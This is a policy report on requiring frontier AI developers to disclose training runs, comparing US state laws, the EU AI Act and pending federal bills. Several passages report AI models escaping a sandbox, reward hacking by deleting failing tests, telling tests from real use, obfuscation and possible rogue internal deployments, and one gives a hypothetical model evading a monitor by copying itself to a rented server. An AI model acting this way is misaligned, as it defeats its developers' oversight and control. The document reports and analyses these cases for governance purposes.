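# Mandatory disclosure of frontier AI training runs, and its extension to deployment bans and compute controls after loss-of-control incidents

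## Why would a government want to know about an AI model while it is still being trained?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. US laws identify them by the amount of computation used in training, with a threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Until recently, governments learned of a new frontier model when the public did, from the company's announcement. Mandatory disclosure of training runs would inform governments earlier, by requiring a developer to tell a regulator, and in part the public, what it is training and what it finds during training. A training run here means all the computation, whether done at once or in stages, that produces a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output.

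### How developers build a frontier model

In pre-training, the first stage, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images and other material, and the model's parameters shift little by little until it captures the patterns in them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model can acquire dangerous knowledge at this stage. Belfield's *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) gives the example of a training set rich in biological sequence data, which may leave a model with abilities that could serve a vaccine laboratory or a weapons programme.

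The model then undergoes reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks, a checking process scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. The score is only a proxy for the goal, so if deleting a failing software test raises the score as much as fixing the software, training strengthens the deletion too. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that more capable models get better at cheating, to the point of bypassing safety guardrails where it is rewarded.

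In many training tasks, the model writes and runs code or uses tools inside a sandbox, a computing environment that the developer has closed off from the outside. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model that was still in training and not yet being considered for release got around its sandbox's internet restrictions and reached an external chatbot. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the monitoring system flagged it and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically, and staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. The company then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's own account.

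Developers usually alternate between training a model and testing it for skills such as hacking, until the results meet their specification. These tests can miss a dangerous ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations.

The developer's own staff then start using the model internally. In its November 2026 policy, as summarised by ITHome, OpenAI accepts that risk rises at this stage, because employees can give a model access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. Release to customers is the last stage, and may never happen.

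Outsiders cannot assume that a model is unused until its training ends, because development and internal use can overlap. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available inside the company from 24 February 2026, and that the public heard of the model on 7 April. Anthropic has also said that staff used it widely during the later stages of its development.

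### What "loss of control" means

Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside the control of its developer or operator. In a hypothetical case, a company asks a model to speed up its nightly software builds. A monitoring program keeps ending jobs that run too long, so the model finds a password in a settings file and copies its job to a rented server elsewhere. Engineers stop the original job, but the copy runs for two days before anyone finds it and turns it off.

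Whether that counts as loss of control depends on the definition. The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, a guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, covers risks from humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, 2025). Two days without a working off switch arguably fits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for systems outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control", and the engineers in the example did regain it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) found no common definition and proposed three degrees instead. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage that people can still contain, perhaps at great cost, while "strict"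 loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction. The runaway build job is a deviation. Most events that a regulator would hear about are probably deviations too, so it matters exactly where a law sets its threshold.

### Four kinds of rule

Suppose a company starts a training run in January and hopes to release the model in September. A *disclosure* rule requires it to give the authorities certain information by certain dates, then lets it continue. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, is largely a disclosure law. It requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use, but Delaney and colleagues point out that it sets no minimum standard for the plan's contents.

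A *testing duty* goes further and requires the company to examine the model for named hazards, regardless of its own plan. The EU's code requires its signatories to assess loss of control in this way. Under *licensing*, the company may not start the run, or may not release the model, until an authority gives permission, as with a new medicine.

A *restriction order* lets the government tell a company to stop if stated grounds arise, but the company needs no permission to begin. Two US bills from July 2026 would create this power. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action against systems that could cause catastrophic harm, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce a similar power and combine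 it with disclosure duties. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists that bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Both bills lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress enacts them by then.

This section argues only that a regulator should know about training runs, which does not show that it should be able to veto them.

### The case for disclosure before release

The case for disclosure during training has three premises: developers hold the evidence about their models, they use the strongest models internally before releasing them, and a regulator that learns of a model only at release is too late to do much. Each premise has some support but also faces a serious objection.

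Few would dispute that developers hold evidence about a model's behaviour while it is still being trained. Anthropic's April 2026 system card (the document of test results that a company publishes about a model) has separate sections on an assessment before internal use and on monitoring of behaviour during training. In a risk summary from the same spring, Anthropic reports that the model showed a willingness to take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks and that earlier versions, in rare cases, engaged in active obfuscation. The company judged the overall risk to be very low. It may have been right, but nobody outside the company could check while the work was under way.

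Outsiders see such material when a company lets them. The independent evaluator METR spent a month in early 2026 assessing the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to the models' raw reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concludes that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, though not to make it highly robust. A regulator would want to know this, and also that any company could redact what it liked or withdraw silently before approving the use of its information.

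Officials might not be able to use the evidence even if they had it. In its criticism of a proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, or even chemical and biological capability. It also objects that the proposal leaves a government centre to develop these methods later, together with the firms it is evaluating. The institute adds that a 2022 US law on reporting cyber incidents still has no settled definition of a reportable incident after four years.

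This objection is partly right. Some disclosures don't depend on contested science, such as when a run starts and ends, how much computing power it will use, and who will test the result. Belfield adds that officials can check such facts against one another, since computing power, training time and data together suggest how capable a model should be, and a mismatch is a reason to ask questions. But a regulator without technical staff would get little from reports on deceptive behaviour, and if a disclosure law does not pay for such staff, those reports will mostly be filed rather than used. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) take a more hopeful view in *Trust but Verify*, a study of how to implement SB 53. In their view, disclosure generates the evidence that later policy needs, and government bodies build up the means to verify it.

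In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) at the safety organisation Apollo Research gave the fullest early treatment of the claim about internal use. They argue that a model that can do research is most valuable to a company that keeps it to itself, because researchers are the company's scarcest labour and selling access would help competitors catch up. Safeguards may also be weaker inside the company. Companies make their products safe partly to protect their reputation with customers, and that pressure is absent when only staff use the model. Some staff also work with "helpful-only" versions that never refuse a request. Internal models may also have unusual permissions to read the company's code and research, write the code that trains their successors, and deploy that code without human review.

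The paper derives two threats from this. In one, a model that covertly pursues its own goals helps build the next model, gaining resources and influence over its successors undetected. In the other, a company privately speeds up its own research so much that it accumulates power no democratic institution can see or check. Stix and colleagues acknowledged that they had almost no public information on what internal models could access, and much of this was conjecture in April 2025.

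Evidence now supports what Stix and colleagues wrote about incentives and access. Liberty (2026), in *Living One Model Ahead*, quotes the head of OpenAI's coding product calling the Astra model "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available"; the company brought some plans forward by six months. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Anthropic's risk report of the same month described an internal "Model 2" that outperformed its best public model, according to Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026). These facts do not show a model covertly shaping its successor. METR's finding that rogue deployments would have been small and fragile in early 2026 is some evidence against that happening at the time, though METR expected them to become substantially more robust within months.

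The same evidence explains why companies resist disclosure. If a company has a private six-month lead, rivals would benefit from knowing about it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) accepts that disclosure could reveal a new pre-training run well before release, and that a visible shift of computing power towards internal research might push competitors to hurry. Details of safeguards could also help an adversary, or a misaligned model, to evade them. The paper proposes giving the public summaries, sometimes after a delay, and giving regulators or trusted auditors the details in confidence. This addresses most of the commercial concern, provided the regulator can keep the details secret, but some risk remains because confidential files could be stolen.

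Early notice would add little if companies released models within a few weeks of first using them internally. Delaney and colleagues report that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launch, and that such periods have since shortened. More recent evidence, however, points towards longer gaps. Mills, drawing on more than two dozen sources in November 2026, describes a debate at Anthropic and OpenAI over whether to stop releasing future frontier models and keep them for internal use. The July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face also involved unreleased models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training.

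A disclosure duty that begins at release never covers a model that the developer keeps for internal use. Even the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has this gap in one provision. It would require a transparency report before or when a developer deploys a model, and it defines deploying as making the model available to a third party. A separate clause would make large developers report catastrophic risks from internal use. Chan's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that tests before release do nothing about misbehaviour during training or internal use, and notes that society demands strong precautions from pathogen laboratories and nuclear developers long before anyone deploys their work.

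The strongest objection to disclosure during training is that signals from the middle of a run are weak. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and found that the evidence as a whole makes loss of control only "weakly plausible". No study generalised well from the laboratory to real conditions. A half-trained model is even harder to judge, because another month of training may remove a worrying behaviour or produce a new one.

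Uuk and colleagues recommend better evaluation and incident reporting, and they do not conclude that regulators should wait. Their grade measures the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the event, and the models in their review date from mid-2025 or earlier. The review is a good argument against stopping a run automatically because of one bad test score, but a poor argument against telling the government about the score, since they complain that evidence from real conditions is sparse. Early notice may also make officials calmer. Belfield warns that governments caught by surprise tend to overreact and impose badly aimed clampdowns.

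The remaining objection is cost. Industry critics of an earlier federal draft attacked its "aggressive auditing regime and data-sharing requirements", in a comment quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Belfield answers that a company planning a frontier training run already has the basic facts, and that writing them down costs a small fraction of what the run does. This is convincing for disclosing dates and computing power, but less so for requirements to run new tests. Charnock and colleagues concede that the more demanding evaluations need substantial infrastructure, and suggest reporting scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner.

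This reasoning supports a modest duty to disclose that applies to every frontier developer all the time. It does not justify a government halting anything, and it leaves open what should happen when a report contains something alarming. The two-stage policy fills that gap by requiring developers to disclose now and letting the government restrict a model, or the computing power behind it, only if an event that the law has defined in advance occurs. The FRONTIER Act comes close to this design. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes both routine reporting and emergency orders that can suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use, though the bill ties those orders to a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, whether or not an incident has already happened.

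## What must developers already disclose, and at what point?

Developers of frontier models already have disclosure duties in three US states and the EU, but few require disclosure while a model is training. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition of amendments that brought it close to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that offers a large enough model in Europe, and its Code of Practice sets out one way to comply.

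To see when each rule applies, suppose again that a company starts a training run in January and hopes to release the model in September. The year is 2027, so New York's act is in force, and the company's annual revenue is well above $500 million, which makes it one of the "large" developers with the heaviest duties in California.

### January: the run begins

No US state requires the company to announce the run. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for the staff of AI companies, explains that SB 53 covers a developer once it has begun training a model with 10²⁶ operations. The law therefore applies from the start of the run, but starting the run does not trigger a reporting deadline.

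The company must already have a "frontier AI framework" on its website, describing how it assesses catastrophic risks, works with outside evaluators and protects its models' parameters from theft. These risks include a model evading the control of its developer or users. A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the framework covers the company's models in general, so a reader could learn from it which tests the company plans to run on its next model without learning that the model is in training.

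According to Kodama and Chen, New York's law is quite similar to California's but requires a more detailed framework. It also requires large developers to register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and its penalties rise from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for later ones. Illinois's law follows the same pattern.

Under Article 52 of the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it will. Because companies allocate computing power long before a run starts, the Commission's guidelines state that they are expected to estimate the total before the main pre-training begins. The company in the example should therefore notify the Commission at about the time it starts the run, and perhaps earlier. Of the duties described here that are now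 law, only this one requires a developer to tell a government about a particular frontier run before the run is over. However, the notice only has to show that the model meets the threshold. It need not contain test results, which do not yet exist.

### February to May: the model is training

Companies that have signed the Code of Practice must test a model during the training run but do hardly any reporting. They must set points in development, for example after a certain amount of computation, at which they run lighter evaluations of the unfinished model. They don't have to send each result to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, but the results contribute to a report due at release.

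A company that hasn't signed may end up disclosing more. Meta declined to sign, and Kodama and Chen quote Commission guidance under which such companies must show by other means that they comply. Under the same guidance, they can expect more requests for information, and for access to evaluate models, throughout a model's lifecycle. If the AI Office made those requests often, it could learn a good deal during training. Its officials would need to know what to ask for, which again depends on technical staff.

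The US state laws have no equivalent. Passing 10²⁶ operations in, say, April produces no report from a company that is already covered.

### June: staff start using the model

Recurring reports begin with internal use. Under SB 53, a large developer that assesses the catastrophic risks of using its frontier models internally must send summaries of those assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule and tells the office in writing.

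This is useful because it covers models that the company may never release, but the statutory wording that Kodama and Chen reproduce leaves two gaps. The company must summarise only the assessments it has made, so how much the office learns depends on how much the company's own framework commits it to assess. Three months is also long compared with recent intervals between internal use and release. Anthropic publicly announced Mythos Preview about six weeks after first using it internally, so a quarterly summary could easily have arrived too late.

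The EU's AI Act may not cover models that a company uses only internally. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A company that keeps a model for its own research could argue that this exclusion applies as long as the company doesn't sell the model. The notification duty supports the opposite reading, because it depends on computation and falls due before the model is on the market.

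### September: release

Developers disclose most of the information at release. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give basic product details, including the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and state the extent to which they involved outside evaluators.

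Of the three laws enacted in California, New York and Illinois, only Illinois's SB 315 requires an independent audit. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies that runs to June 2026, traces how the other two states dropped the requirement. California legislators added it to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final text. New York's RAISE Act included it at first but lost it after fierce opposition.

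In Europe, the company must give the AI Office a full report on the model by the time it goes on the market. The code also asks signatories to have independent external evaluators test each new frontier model, unless it counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Kodama and Chen note that the code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days of access before release. For a September launch, they would have the model by early August. This is the earliest point at which anyone outside the company is supposed to examine the model, and the evaluators work for the developer, not the government.

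The maximum fines in the EU and California differ by orders of magnitude. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, that is $300 million. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, or 0.01% of the same company's revenue. The EU fines are a recent threat, because signatories have had to follow the code since August 2025 but Kodama and Chen give August 2026 as the start of enforcement. SB 53 also requires smaller developers to report critical safety incidents, but its penalty clause names only large developers and sets no fine for smaller ones that fail to report.

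### After release

From this point on, developers must report serious incidents within 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York, and two to 15 days under the EU code, where the deadline depends on the harm. California also requires developers to review their framework every year and explain any material change within 30 days. Signatories of the EU code update the model reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

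| Point in the model's life | US state laws | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the run | A published framework for all the developer's frontier models; no notice of the run | Notice to the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass 10²⁵ operations |
| During the run | No report on the run | Signatories test at set points and report the results later; officials may request information |
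| Internal use | California: summary of risk assessments, by default every three months | No separate report |
| Release | Public transparency report, at or before release | Full model report to the AI Office |
| Outside check | Optional in California and New York, compulsory in Illinois | External evaluators for most new models |
| After release | Incident reports; California: yearly framework review | Incident reports; updated model reports |
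| Highest penalty | California: $1 million per violation. New York: $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### The federal rule that covered runs under way

The United States once had a rule aimed at training runs in progress. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The order required the Commerce Department, within 90 days, to start requiring ongoing reports from any company developing or showing an intent to develop a "dual-use foundation model". Until Commerce set its own definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

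Companies had to report three things:

- their ongoing or planned training, including the physical and digital security that protected the training process from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's parameters, and how the company protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm, and what the company had done in response.

Until the government issued guidance on such testing, the third item had to include any results on whether the model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, use software to influence real or virtual events, or copy or spread itself. The last of these bears directly on loss of control. A separate clause required anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power.

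In September 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a regulation to make this routine. Each quarter, a company would tell the bureau about any training run above 10²⁶ operations that it planned for the next six months, and about any large cluster. The bureau would then send questions on the subjects in the order, which the company would have 30 days to answer. Officials would normally have known by October about a run planned for the following January, and would have had the right to ask about it while it was under way.

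The bureau never finalised the proposal. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended the reporting duty. The duty had lasted less than 15 months, too short to show whether the reports helped anyone. Critics had also doubted that a defence production law could support a permanent reporting duty for commercial software, and no court settled the point. CSIS traces the high computing thresholds in the US bills to the order, but the state legislatures that adopted its threshold did not require developers to report planned runs.

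Federal policy since then has relied on voluntary cooperation. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 directs agencies to build a framework under which developers may give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

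### The FRONTIER Act

The main attempt to write disclosure into federal statute began on 4 June 2026, two days after that order. Reps. Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that ranged from teacher training to frontier safety. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the sponsors split it up because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July. The safety rules for the largest models became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act.

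Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July, the same week as the news about OpenAI's agents. They were joined by Republicans Erin Houchin and Scott Franklin and Democrats Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam. In the launch statement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Houchin cited a model's escape from its developer's testing environment as an incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

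The bill would set three tiers of duties, based on a developer's revenue and spending on AI. Every frontier developer would have to publish a transparency report at or before deployment and report critical safety incidents. A large developer would also have to publish a framework, pay for a yearly independent audit of whether it follows that framework, and send the government a summary of risks from internal use every three months. A very large developer would have to do all of this and retain an independent verifier, licensed by the government, to judge whether its safeguards are adequate. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the regulations and receive the reports. The bill would also authorize emergency orders.

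Much of the federal bill follows California's SB 53, but with stricter requirements. The Under Secretary would have to write a minimum standard for frameworks within 180 days, whereas California sets none. Companies would also need the Under Secretary's agreement to submit internal-use summaries at any interval other than three months, while California lets them choose their own timetable. Both cap fines at $1 million per violation, but the U.S. House of Representatives' bill text counts each day as a separate violation, so a single failure that lasted a month could cost about $30 million.

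The bill would forbid a large developer to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement would list the company's names, office addresses, main owners and three contact people, but it would contain nothing about any model, so it would not give advance notice of particular training runs. The fine for not having one would be $10,000 a day.

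The verifier is more promising. It would report to the Under Secretary at least every six months, or more often depending on the risks of the developer's "development, deployment, and internal use" of models, and it could demand any records it reasonably needed. Its reports could describe a model still in training, but no clause requires them to list the runs in progress. The duty also applies only to the very largest developers, and starts a year or more after the government licenses the first verifier.

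The bill has not become law and has little time left. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action since the bill was referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on the day it was introduced. In September, Obernolte told a conference that he hoped for a hearing in November and a combined package ready for a floor vote in December. Then the Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that by the end of November Trahan was rewriting the bill and might advance it without Obernolte. He had not signed on to her changes. On 19 November she published a summary of the new version, but not the full text. H.R. 9925 now seems likely to lapse in early January, and the rewritten bill would then probably be the starting point for the next Congress. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities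 And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects the new majorities to press for frontier safety rules but cautions that divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain.

### One national rule, or several?

Trahan's largest change concerns preemption, the power of Congress to displace state law. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting. States could still protect minors, regulate how businesses use AI and set terms for their own purchases. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the laws the clause targets. Lawyers may dispute the word "new", since two of those laws predate the drafting of the bill, but the sponsors clearly intend the clause to cover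 all three.

The clause in H.R. 9925 has no end date, although reports on the debate sometimes attribute a three-year limit to it. That limit comes from the June discussion draft, which would have frozen a wider range of state laws on how developers build models. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objecting that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Within the three areas the H.R. 9925 clause covers, his objection applies more strongly to that clause than to the draft.

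The industry argues that companies need one set of rules. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said on the same panel that inconsistent state requirements cost money, fall hardest on small businesses and may drive services out of some states. His association counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 were enacted. It estimates federal savings from preemption at about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure depends on the association's assumptions about adoption and productivity.

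These numbers are weak evidence about frontier disclosure because they count AI laws of every kind, from chatbots to hiring. Only three states have enacted frontier safety laws, and these don't affect small businesses, which do not train models with 10²⁶ operations. The three laws are also similar. CSIS finds that they share a core of published safety frameworks, risk assessment and mitigation, which the EU code shares too. A company that met New York's 72-hour deadline would have little trouble meeting California's 15-day one.

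Some defenders of state authority make a better argument for a national rule, which is that a model that escapes its developer does not stay in California. Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. The National Governors Association took a similar position on 22 November. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that the governors want Washington to oversee national and international risks and the states to govern how people use AI in fields they already regulate. Under that division, frontier disclosure is a federal responsibility.

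But the governors' division assumes that Washington does the job, and so far only the states have done it. Compulsory audits, for example, failed in California and New York but became law in Illinois, and weeks later they appeared in H.R. 9925. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state laws. Had Congress imposed one, there would have been no Illinois law to point to. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in a letter of 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the three-year freeze. They predicted that the technology industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court" against state measures.

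The June draft included whistleblower protections for employees, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but the July bill dropped them. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation. California's protections for AI staff might survive the preemption clause, which covers disclosures by developers, not by their employees. But those protections would be less useful if developers no longer had the duties whose violation employees could report.

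Timing is also a problem, though the drafters could easily fix it. The preemption clause has no start date of its own, so it would take effect on enactment. But large developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks, and the government would have 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports. For some months, a company could be free of California's framework requirement and not yet subject to the federal one.

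A federal duty can disappear with a change of president, as the 2023 order did. A statute is harder to remove, but an administration that disliked it could decline to enforce it, and under preemption the states could not fill the gap with their own laws. H.R. 9925 partly addresses this problem by letting state attorneys general opt in to receive incident reports and sue for the penalties. Critics of the bill usually give this safeguard too little weight.

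Trahan's rewrite would replace the displacement clause with what its supporters call floor preemption, under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argued for something similar on the December panel. He wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections and courts to resolve direct conflicts in the ordinary way. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide which state laws are more protective. That would be hard to judge if a state law had a shorter deadline but a weaker audit than the federal one.

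For disclosure, a federal floor seems better than exclusive federal control. A company can usually meet both federal and state reporting duties by filing two reports, or the same report twice if officials accept the same form. Conflicts would arise mainly where a state required a company to publish something that federal law kept secret, and Congress could address those cases specifically. The case for exclusive federal control is much stronger for orders that stop a model, since a company can't obey both a government that suspends the model and one that allows it.

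### What officials would know in April

By April 2027, the company in the example is three months into its run. It has notified the European Commission that the model will pass the EU threshold. California has the company's general framework and perhaps a summary of risks from the internal use of older models. The US federal government has whatever the company has chosen to share. If something has gone badly wrong during training, the company might have to report it, depending on how each law defines an incident. Otherwise, the company does not have to tell any US official that the run exists.

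H.R. 9925 would change this only slightly, through the verifier's reports. The American AI Security Act, which Reps. Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, would not change it. That bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a model and information about its training and safety tests, but only before initial release or a substantially modified deployment. The agency would then have 30 days to review the model, with a possible extension of 30 more. The bill is before two House committees and, like the others, lapses in January.

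Trahan's new version comes closer. According to Lau and colleagues, it would require developers to disclose recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI systems to build their own successors largely without people, and to let auditors examine it. That work happens inside the company before release, often during training, so the duty to disclose it would have to apply then too. Until the text appears, it is unclear whether the duty would cover each run or only a company's general practice. Under current law, governments get one brief notice near the start of a run, a periodic summary once staff are using the model, and nearly everything else at release.

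## Which developers and training runs should be covered?

Most of the duties described so far apply only if a developer trains a model with enough computing power, or compute. A developer can estimate how much compute a run will use before it starts, as the EU already expects. Lawmakers could instead have identified dangerous models by their abilities, but nobody can test those until the model exists.

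Compute also separates the largest developers from everyone else. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024), a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that cutting-edge training costs millions of dollars and usually needs specialised hardware, so a threshold can leave out small companies, universities and individual researchers. The paper also warns that compute does not track every risk and is an imprecise indicator of how harmful a model may be. It therefore recommends using the threshold as a filter to pick out models for closer attention.

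A model just under the threshold is about as dangerous as one just over it. LawAI accepts this in its comments on a draft California report, but replies that governments manage with such thresholds in every other field.

### Counting the operations

Engineers estimate the compute for pre-training with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, N counts only the parameters in use.

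A hypothetical run has 10¹² parameters and 4 × 10¹³ tokens, so the formula gives 6 × 10¹² × 4 × 10¹³ = 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations. The developer has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the chips average 40% of that rate because they spend much of their time waiting for data, together they perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, and the run takes 6 million seconds, or about 69 days. It crosses the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations on day 3 and the US threshold of 10²⁶ on day 29.

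These dates matter little in the US for a company that has trained a frontier model before, because the laws already cover it. When a newcomer's duties start depends on the law's wording. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers a developer that has begun training and "has used, or intends to use" enough compute. A newcomer planning the invented run is therefore covered on day 1.

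The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act leaves out the words about intention. It covers an entity that "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model and defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations. A newcomer could argue that it has no frontier model until day 29, when the run is more than 40% complete. After the law's first year, a developer would have 90 days from first qualifying as "large" to publish its safety framework. If the 90 days start on day 29, the deadline falls on day 119, seven weeks after pre-training ends. Even if they start on day 1, it falls on day 91, still after pre-training ends.

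The EU notice would come sooner, because even a company that failed to foresee crossing 10²⁵ FLOP would have to notify the Commission by day 17. Congress could remove most of the American ambiguity by copying California's wording, but it would also have to shorten the 90-day period if it wanted a newcomer's framework before the run ended.

### Tests of revenue and spending

A compute threshold alone would put the same duties on a start-up training its first frontier model as on Google. Legislators have therefore added financial tests, mostly to decide which developers get the heavier duties.

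California uses a revenue threshold, which the bill's sponsors raised from $100 million to $500 million a year to address opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The June 2026 draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act also used $500 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Utah's HB 286 did too, but Broadband Breakfast reports that it died in the state Senate this year.

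Revenue is easy to check, but it measures a company's sales, while the risk comes from the models it trains. In July, Obernolte and Trahan added a test based on spending on AI development. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), bases its test only on training spending. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) sets its threshold by the market cost of the compute rather than the number of computing operations.

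| Rule | Compute test | Financial test |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | More than 10²⁶ operations | None for basic duties. "Large": revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year |
| FRONTIER Act (pending) | More than 10²⁶ operations | None for basic duties. "Large": revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over 36 months. "Very large": above $5 billion and at least $10 billion |
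| AI Kill Switch Act (pending) | Compute worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices | At least $500 million of revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year |
| ARI's blueprint (proposal) | At least 10²⁶ operations, used or intended | At least $100 million spent on training in the past year |

The FRONTIER Act would reassess each developer's tier on the first day of every month, whereas California's law uses the previous calendar year. A start-up whose sales rose sharply in February would therefore stay out of California's large tier until the following January. The federal bill would also count spending whether the company books it as an expense or as an investment, which makes the figure harder to adjust through accounting choices.

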